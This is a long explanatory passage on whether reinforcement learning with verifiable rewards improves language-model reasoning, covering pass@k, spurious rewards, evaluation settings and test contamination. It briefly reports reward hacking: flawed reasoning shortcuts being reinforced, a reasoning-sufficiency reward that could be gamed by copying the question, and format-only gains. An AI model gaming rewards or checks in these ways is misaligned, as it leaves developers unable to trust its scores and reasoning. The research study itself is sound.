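Some measures that take less compute recovered part of the coverage in single runs. Stopping at step 300 instead of 1,000 gave a pass@1 of 25.0% and a pass@256 of 70.2%. Leaving out the problems that anchoring would have protected gave a pass@1 of 26.7% and a pass@256 of 70.5%. Anchoring preserves rare solutions that the base model already has, but it can't add new ones. Zhou tested it on one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

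### Right answers from wrong reasoning

More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model can reach the correct one through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that much of base models' success at large k comes from such lucky guesses.

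Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. The formula is the same, except that c is now the number of attempts that meet both conditions. If only one of the two rollouts that answered the divisor problem correctly had sound reasoning, the score over four attempts would be 1 − C(7, 4)/C(8, 4) = 50%, instead of 79%.

Wen and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO. An 8-billion-weight DeepSeek reasoning model graded each solution several times. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter count at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Its advantage was less apparent on two easier tests, whose problems the base model solved within a few tries, perhaps partly from memory. It had no advantage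 on Minerva.

They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of rollouts contain sound reasoning, which reaches the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning reaches it 10% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.26 and the standard deviation 0.44, so the average advantage is +1.46 for sound rollouts and −0.36 for flawed ones. On average, training therefore favours sound reasoning. But if a flawed shortcut often reaches the right answer, training may reinforce it. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

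Human checks give less support to the idea that base models mostly guess. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME problems, after removing those that were easy to guess, they found at least one sound solution in five of six clear cases for the base model and four of six for the trained one. The samples are tiny, and they checked only whether each problem had at least one sound solution.

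Such grading is also hard. One AIME problem gives the numbers of residents who own each of four things and asks how many own all four. Yue and colleagues print a base-model solution as an example of correct reasoning. The model reaches a contradiction twice, starts again each time, and then arrives at the right answer, 73. On the way, it makes two addition mistakes that cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The method is sensible, so whether a grader would accept the solution depends on how strict they are about arithmetic.

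With 1,024 attempts per problem, even a grader that seldom makes mistakes will pass some bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues therefore also report stricter scores, which count a solution only if it passes every check, and the trained model's scores stayed high. This is good evidence that training improved this one model's mathematical reasoning. It doesn't prove that the base model lacked the ability, since a method that appears once in 5,000 attempts would usually not show up in 1,024.

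### Evidence that training can add abilities

Some longer or more carefully designed runs do raise pass@k. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training but also reported some loss in pass@k. Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before the model had explored much. Wen and colleagues also cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which reported statistically significant gains at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on a programming test. The programming result suggests that guessing isn't the whole explanation, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

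Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, address the problem that a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. In each of three rounds, they sample 256 answers per training problem to find problems the model rarely or never solves. A stronger teacher model writes solutions to 20 of these, ten that the model rarely solves and ten slightly too hard for it. They fine-tune the model on these solutions, then continue GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

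Across five models and three mathematics tests, this curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of those cases, and the totals imply that they no longer solved 38 that they had solved before.

This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the GRPO that followed. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues used to grade competition solutions solves none of the 2024 AIME problems here on the first attempt, and only 15.2% of MATH500. If its answers ran past a length limit or came in the wrong format, training may have taught it to finish its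 answers or format them correctly, and it may already have been able to solve some of the "new" problems.

Artificial tasks allow a cleaner test because researchers know exactly what the model has practised. If one skill reverses a word and another doubles each letter, a composed task requires both in order. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same 24 text-transforming skills and found that a reinforcement learning stage after fine-tuning substantially improved accuracy on combinations that neither stage had included.

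Similar gains appear in mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one supplied a number needed in the next, trained models on these pairs, and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-weight model trained this way averaged 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RL, and a 30-billion-weight model averaged 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The trained models succeeded with more numbers than they had practised on and with unfamiliar tree shapes. They learned balanced trees first, and some lopsided ones remained difficult throughout.

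Other experiments found much less. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed when a problem needed two of them together. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In *Select and Improve* (2026), an RL stage extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when fine-tuning had included two-part problems. Without those examples, the same RL stage brought no improvement, even though the model had every individual skill. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

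### Conditions that could reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement may come from the length of the solutions. Suppose a problem takes 20 consecutive steps, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 90%. If the steps are independent, the chance of a complete solution rises from about one in a million to 12%. Seeing the base model succeed once would take about a million attempts on average, which is impractical, so training would seem to have added a new ability even though it only made each step more reliable. On a two-step problem, the same improvement would look like better reliability.

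The difficulty of the RL problems also matters. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) controlled what a model saw at every stage of training and found that RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were hard for the model but still within reach. This fits both the losses Zhou describes and the gains Cai and colleagues obtained by using a teacher to bring problems within reach.

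The training tasks also need to require the ability that developers want. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on composed tasks carried over to the individual skills, but practice on individual skills might not be enough for composition. This would explain the failures in *OMEGA*, where training left out problems that needed both skills, and the success of *Composition-RL*. A developer who wants a model to plan long programming jobs should therefore train it on whole jobs in the RL stage, and perhaps on a few worked examples beforehand.

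Longer training helps only under some of these conditions. In Yue and colleagues' run, 300 more steps on the same 2,000 problems reduced coverage, whereas *ProRL* attributes an increase in coverage to prolonged training. Task variety and protection against narrowing could plausibly explain the difference, but no experiment here isolates their effects. Most published studies use open models with at most 32 billion weights, so they provide little evidence about the results of the much larger training runs at leading companies.

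The most useful evidence for an individual claim is a full pass@k curve for the model before and after training, with a count of the problems it became able to solve and those it can no longer solve. A developer who reports only the gains may be overlooking an equal number of losses.

### A few decisions in each solution

Editing a model's output as it writes can show which of the changes from training raise its score. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and a version they had trained with GRPO. Training had raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

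The base model and the trained model ran side by side on the same partly written solution. When their most probable next tokens matched, the base model continued as usual. When they differed, the trained model's choice went into the text, and the base model continued from there. The trained model supplied only about 4% of tokens, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

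A small share of tokens can still have a large effect, because each token depends on the ones before it. The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248.

Zhang and colleagues then tested simpler explanations on the same problems.

| How the solution was written | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 30.0% |
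| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same opening, then the base model's own top token wherever the two models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's top token wherever the two models differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

The trained model almost always opened with "Alright", and making the base model open the same way recovered 35% of the gain. This opening may steer the base model towards text in which someone works through a problem at length. Extending it to "Alright, I" recovered only about half as much, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The later token choices added another 5.2 points. Most of that benefit depended on using the trained model's tokens, because always using the base model's most likely token at the same places helped much less.

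The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but more frequent self-checking may not explain the gain, because inserting "Wait" by rule more than halved accuracy. Pausing helps when a solution has gone wrong but can derail one that is on track. In successful mixed solutions to problems the base model had always failed, words such as "Wait" made up under 3% of the replacements, and three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Many of those were probably harmless paraphrases, so the count doesn't show which decisions mattered.

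Another test used *power sampling* to check whether training only makes the base model's likely answers more likely. This method imitates that effect without training, here by sampling answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 by two to four points but did not consistently raise it on the AIME, where more of the long answers ended in repetition or without a result. At least with this method and length limit, making likely answers more likely did not reproduce the effect of training.

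Borrowing single tokens also avoided much of the loss of variety. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the mixture 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model might be chance. The mixture can therefore use the trained model's better decisions without taking on its narrower range of solutions. Answering questions this way takes a lot of compute, since both models must run for every token. The result also doesn't show that either model alone could do as well.

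### Self-checking before any reinforcement learning

Base models already go back over earlier steps, though this habit grew during R1-Zero's training. The Qwen model that rejected a negative number of residents and started again had had no RL training. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies that found backtracking and checking in base models, including *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025). They also cite *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), which argues that training mainly teaches a model when to use such behaviours.

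The failed "Wait" rules are consistent with that view but don't establish it, since a poorly timed rule would fail even if the view were wrong. A better test would keep only the trained model's own pauses and compare them with equally frequent pauses placed by rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest this test but did not run it. A transcript full of second thoughts is weak evidence that training worked unless those second thoughts catch mistakes.

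### When the answer does not depend on the reasoning

When we judge how a model reasons by reading its solution, we assume that the written steps led to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with two measures.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) is the effect of the written reasoning on the model's answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and calculate how probable the model's final answer is at that point:

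CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

T is the length of the reasoning in tokens, pₖ is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which is zero when they are equal and grows as they differ more. CIR is close to zero if a model already gives "24" a probability of 95% before it has factorised 360 and the rest of its reasoning doesn't change that probability, but high if "24" becomes likely only near the end.

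*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether the written steps are enough to reach an answer without the question. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. For example, "360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, so multiply 4, 3 and 2" would probably pass, but "Factorise the number and apply the formula" would fail. Reasoning can pass even if steps are missing or the answer is wrong.

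Yu and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned, 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle from ReasoningGym. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR fell on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. On matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy could rise while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points.

To test whether the model needed the reasoning, the team trained it again to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering did about five points better on average. On tasks where either measure was high, training with reasoning did 18 points better. The written steps therefore helped on some tasks but not on others, and accuracy alone would not have shown which. Competition mathematics may well be among the tasks that need written steps, but a reasoning grader like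 the one Wen and colleagues used can't confirm this just by reading the solutions.

One remedy is to fine-tune the model on good reasoning before the RL stage. For eight tasks where both CIR and SR had ended near zero, the team collected explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini and trained the model on the reasoning without the final answers. With 64 examples followed by the usual RL stage, CIR reached about 0.4, compared with roughly 0.05 without the examples, and SR reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Final accuracy was also higher, at about 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples and about 30% with none.

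The other remedy needs no examples. It adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer, with equal weight in the best setting. Rewarding one generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. An SR reward could lead a model to copy the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also scored the results with paraphrases of the question removed, and the improvement remained. Neither reward provides information about how to solve a task, and adding them did not reliably raise accuracy where the starting model had almost no success.

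## Comparing the trained model with a fair baseline

To find out what an RL stage did, an evaluator compares the model before and after the stage and keeps everything else the same, including the prompt, the answer format, the maximum answer length, the sampling settings, the tools and the program that marks the answers. For R1's final RL stage, the right baseline is R1 after its second fine-tuning, which gives a gain of 1.7 points on the AIME. Using R1 after its first fine-tuning as the baseline would give a gain of 20.8 points, but most of that gain came from other stages.

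### Settings that move a score

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much evaluation settings change the scores of nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Changing only the temperature moved a model's average score by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which limits each choice to the most probable tokens, moved it by up to 8 points. Running the same test on different computing clusters changed one model's AIME score by up to 8 points. Two popular evaluation programs gave identical scores for one model but scores 4.5 points apart for another. A low limit on output length also reduced scores because it cut off solutions before they reached an answer.

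A higher score from learning the answer format can easily be mistaken for better reasoning. Suppose the marking program for the divisor problem accepts only answers inside a box. A base model that works out 24 and ends with "so there are 24 divisors" scores zero. A short RL stage teaches it to use the box, and its score rises although it is no better at counting divisors. Putting a few worked examples with boxed answers in the base model's prompt, or using a marking program that recognises unboxed answers, removes most of the trained model's formatting advantage.

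Using identical settings for both models can also be unfair. Instruction-tuned models do worse without their chat template, the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins, while some base models do better without one. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the best temperature and top-p for each model and then keeping them fixed across tests. Evaluators should tune the baseline's settings as much as the trained model's, preferably on problems that are not in the test.

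### Why product releases are a poor comparison

Two product releases usually differ in far more than one RL stage. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the result of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could come from any of these. The launch table also lists each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, which favours a model tested at more levels.

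The largest jump in that table, from 7.8% to 99.9%, is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Part of the jump comes from a change of *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and controls what the model can remember. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's own harness.

OpenAI had explained the reason for the change in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them. Without any change to the model's weights, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it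 used about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested Astra both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives these scores on its semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's settings and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its own best result in the standard harness by 34 points. The like-for-like comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. That is still a very large improvement, but it is a difference between releases. Readers can easily repeat the mismatched comparison, because ARC Prize's *Results* list has 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6.

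Which harness to use depends on the purpose. A customer choosing a product cares about the provider's settings, while a shared minimal harness makes it easier to compare models from different companies. Someone judging an RL stage should ideally run both the starting model and the trained model in the provider's harness and in the shared one. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning visible, so a harness that deletes it may hurt the trained model more than the starting model. If the trained model beats the starting model in only one harness, the RL stage may mainly have taught it to work in that harness.

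### How large chance is

Even with identical settings, a score varies by chance. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar problems would give. For one run on 30 problems at 50% accuracy, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 18 points on either side of the measured score.

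This error has two sources, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise is variation between runs, because a model that samples its answers may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Data noise is variation between problems, because another 30 problems might have suited the model better or worse. If the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ, and the evaluator averages K attempts at each of n problems, then

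SE² = [ Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K ] / n

Suppose a model always solves ten of the 30 problems, solves another ten half the time and never solves the rest. The variation between runs is then 5.3 points and the variation between problems is 7.5, which combine to 9.1. Averaging ten runs cuts the variation between runs to 1.7 but leaves the variation between problems unchanged, so the total falls only to 7.6. Reducing it much further requires more problems rather than more runs. If the claim is only about these 30 problems, the variation between problems doesn't matter.

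A before-and-after study can do much better by comparing the models problem by problem. Suppose training raises the success rate on the ten uncertain problems from 50% to 80% and changes nothing else. The average rises by 10 points, from 50% to 60%. The standard error of that gain depends heavily on how the evaluator calculates it:

| Method | One run of each model | Very many runs of each model |
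|---|---|---|
| Treat the two scores as independent | 12.8 points | 10.9 points |
| Take the difference on each problem | 7.2 points | 2.6 points |

Hard problems tend to be hard for both models, so most of the variation between problems cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each problem. Repeated sampling then becomes worthwhile. In this example, the 10-point gain is convincing only in the bottom right cell. The paired standard error is the standard deviation of the per-problem differences divided by √n. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects it to a test for more than two models.

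Attempts at the same problem form a cluster and tend to succeed or fail together. A common mistake is to count each attempt as a new problem, which makes the standard error too small. In this example, treating 64 attempts at each of 30 problems as 1,920 independent results would give a standard error of 1.1 points, when the correct figure is about 7.5. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple once evaluators account for clustering. Questions about the same reading passage need the same correction.

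These calculations don't account for randomness in training. Two RL runs with the same recipe can produce different models, and testing one repeatedly doesn't show how the other would perform. Measuring that variation requires repeating the training, which takes a lot of compute, and many studies report a single run.

### How much of the published gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions, running each smaller test ten times and each larger one three times. The first four models in the table started from versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's solutions, and the last two started from base models.

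| Trained model | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after | MATH500, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 (1.5B) | 28.7% → 28.9% | 22.3% → 21.3% | 84.9% → 85.1% |
| FastCuRL (1.5B) | 28.7% → 36.3% | 22.3% → 27.0% | 84.9% → 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% | 84.9% → 87.8% |
| Light-R1 (7B) | 52.3% → 53.0% | 39.0% → 41.0% | 94.1% → 93.5% |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% | 64.3% → 79.4% |
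| Open Reasoner Zero (7B) | 3.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 15.7% | 64.6% → 83.9% |

Open-RS's developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested its three versions, none was significantly better than the starting model. Among the models that began from DeepSeek's fine-tuned versions, they found robust gains across tests only for DeepScaleR.

This verdict may be slightly harsh. FastCuRL's gain on the 2025 AIME is counted as not significant, and several models' gains are compared with the spread of individual runs, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as one run. When variation is measured for the average, FastCuRL's 4.7-point gain is more than twice its error of about 2.0 points, although that error includes only variation between runs, not between problems.

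RL on base models held up better, with large gains on MATH500. Qwen's own instruction-tuned models often did as well or better, though Open Reasoner Zero beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on five of six tests. Instruction-tuned models are therefore a useful second baseline. Beating the base model shows that a training stage improved it, but a developer deciding whether to use that stage also needs to know whether ordinary fine-tuning would have done as much.

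Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared papers on RL for language models, comparing the scores they reported for models before RL with those in Qwen's official releases or in Hochlehnert and colleagues' retests. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores, and in several cases the model scored worse after RL than the original model did when properly tested. Chandak and colleagues suggest that better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings could have produced the same gains without training.

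The audit compared published figures and did not rerun the models. A better test might raise the trained model's score too, perhaps by as much as it raised the baseline's. The audit therefore shows that the size of the gains is unknown, not that the gains were zero. Measuring them would require the trained weights and the same evaluation program for both models.

### Training with rewards that carry no information

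In *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only the reward rule. One rule rewarded each answer at random with probability one half. Another rewarded only answers that matched a wrong label, taken from problems where the model's most common answer was incorrect.

Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 in their tests but 64.3% in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The last column below compares the trained models with this higher baseline. The comparison is only a rough check because the trained models and the baseline were tested under different conditions.

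| What earned the reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Difference from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Chance | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues' results suggest that the higher baseline is more realistic. They tested three other RL-trained versions of this model under the same conditions as the original, and the trained versions scored 12 to 15 points higher. About half of the 29-point gain from correct rewards may therefore have come from the test settings, though the training runs also differed.

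The results didn't carry over to other model families. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained 15.5 points from correct rewards and essentially nothing from the other rewards. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained about seven points from informative rewards, while spurious ones generally left it no better or made it worse.

A study of a new reward therefore needs a control. A run with random rewards uses the same sampling, number of steps and update rule, but its rewards don't indicate which answers are right, so any gain must come from something else. If a new reward adds 24 points on Qwen and random rewards add 21, only about three points can be attributed to the new reward. On OLMo, the same control makes the gain from correct rewards more convincing.

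### Why random rewards can help

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping. Random rewards raise and lower each token's probability equally often, but clipping does not limit the two directions equally. With ε at 0.2, a token at 90% has an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach, so only its lower limit of 72% can stop a change. A token at 2% can reach both of its limits. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely.

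They tested this explanation by removing clipping in three ways, two of which made only one update per batch so that the limits never applied. None of these runs reproduced the steady improvement within 650 steps, although performance sometimes rose or fell by chance in repeats with other random seeds. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler setting, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO moved towards whichever option the starting model preferred, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not.

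Reinforcing what a model already tends to do helps only if that tendency leads to correct answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and predicted the output, because it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points and that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6.

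Code use explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any answer containing "python", the gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared, but the gain from wrong labels remained on MATH-500 and shrank on harder tests. They suggest that training also reduced repetition, and that many wrong labels were close enough to the truth to reward mostly sound work. With correct rewards, by contrast, the use of code rose at first and then declined as the model got better at solving problems in words, which suggests that it was learning something beyond a habit it already had.

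Later work has narrowed the possible explanations but has not settled on one. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirms that clipping under spurious rewards makes a model's output less varied, but finds that reducing variety is not enough to improve accuracy. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the Qwen results to leaked test questions, whereas Chen and colleagues argue that spurious rewards can help even without leaks. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links such surprising results to how well the starting model already handles the task. That fits the difference between Qwen and the other families, and it means a hard task is a better test of a new reward.

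In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen may not reflect a real improvement in capability. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, spurious and weak rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. The exam has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.5 points is little more than one extra correct answer.

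## Checking whether test questions were in the training data

If Qwen had already seen the test questions, its gains from random rewards would be less surprising. Outsiders can't easily find out, because few companies publish their training data, and because a model can "see" a test in several ways. For the divisor problem, the training data might contain:

| Kind of overlap | Example |
|---|---|
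| Exact copy | "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", with or without a solution |
| Paraphrase | "Find how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly", or a translation |
| Leaked answer | A published answer key that gives "Question 7: 24" |
| Heavy practice | Thousands of divisor problems with other numbers |

All four can enter during pretraining, since websites and code repositories often hold benchmark questions next to their official solutions. Fine-tuning data can contain them in a more concentrated form. Developers often pool questions from many public sets and have a stronger model write the solutions, so any test question in the pool comes with a full worked answer. If they also have a model reword questions to expand the set, the same test question appears in several paraphrases. In RL, the overlap is in the prompts, and the model learns about the answer only through its rewards.

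Heavy practice is the hardest case to judge because the model may have learned a real but narrow skill. Nwadike and colleagues treat it as a milder problem than leaked test questions.

### What a developer with the data can check

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek checked for test questions at each stage of training. For pretraining, the company removed any text that shared a run of ten words (a *10-gram*) with a test question or its reference solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. For fine-tuning and RL, it took mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023 and applied the same filter. DeepSeek acknowledges that this filter can't catch paraphrases, so tests released before 2024 may still be contaminated.

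The base model's pretraining data ended in July 2024, several months after the 2024 AIME, so only the ten-word filter could keep those questions out of pretraining. The pre-2023 rule kept them out of the later stages. Questions from a competition held after July 2024 couldn't have been in the training data at any stage, unless the competition reused old problems. These precautions don't fully cover the smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's solutions, because several of them started from Qwen models that DeepSeek hadn't pretrained.

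Requiring a longer run of matching words produces fewer false alarms but misses copies with small edits. Many unrelated problems could begin with the eight words "Find the number of positive integers less than", so an eight-word filter could flag them by mistake. A ten-word filter can't match the divisor problem, which has only seven words, unless it has a separate rule for short questions.

Developers have found several ways to reduce this compromise. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, takes about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test question and drops a training example only if it contains at least half of them. Together with other checks, this removed 4,187 fine-tuning examples. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a tool that checks the text around each match and removes the document only if enough of that text overlaps. The tool relies mainly on the question,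 but uses the answer as supporting evidence when the question is short or edited. *Light-R1* (2025) combines matching of 32-word runs with a comparison that ignores digits, so it would match the divisor problem to the same question about 504.

*Embedding search* can catch paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer removes training questions that are too similar to a test question, but there is no agreed threshold. *DeepDistill* (2025) removed questions with a similarity above 0.9 to any 2024 AIME problem. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) looks for paraphrases between 0.75 and 0.95, so it would treat a rewording at 0.85 as a possible paraphrase, while the *DeepDistill* filter would keep it. A lower threshold also removes more legitimate practice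 questions, because these may differ from a test question by a single number, as the questions about 360 and 504 do.

A language model can also compare test and training questions directly, which can catch small changes in wording that n-gram filters miss. *MegaScience* (2025) applied such a check to four science datasets, then trained models on the original and cleaned versions. Cleaning lowered scores for three of the four datasets. The largest drop, for SCP-116K, was between 1.3 and 1.9 points. These drops are consistent with the removal of leaked questions, but losing useful practice on similar questions could also cause them.

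### Asking the model to finish the question

Someone without access to the training data can give a model the first part of a test question and see whether it writes the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* did this with Qwen and Llama models. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the opening, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then solved it correctly, while Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

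The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a question, reproduced the rest exactly. The last two tests came out after the Qwen2.5 and Llama models.

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 42.2% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 33.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
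| Qwen3-14B, base | 43.6% | 48.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, after further training | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that the Qwen base models had seen many of the older questions. Good mathematical skills don't help a model guess the exact wording of a question, and the same models couldn't complete the questions in new tests. Some endings are easy to guess, however, and even Llama completed 10% of the 2025 AIME questions when given the first 80% of each. A test's age also isn't a reliable guide to whether a model has seen it, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of the 272 questions in the older Minerva test.

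The researchers also checked whether the model's continuation contained the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME whether it read the whole question or only the first 40%. On the 2025 AIME, it solved five when it read the whole question and none when it read the first 60% or less. On MATH-500, it solved 72.2% of the problems when it read the whole question and 53.6% when it read only the first 60%.

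Llama's base model is a poor comparison for this measure because it correctly answered only 1.6% of the complete MATH-500 questions in this set-up. The instruction-tuned Llama correctly answered 43.6% of the complete questions, and 15.0% when given only the first 60% of each question. Some correct answers to partial questions may therefore come from guessing, or from milder contamination in Llama too, so the exact completions are better evidence of contamination.

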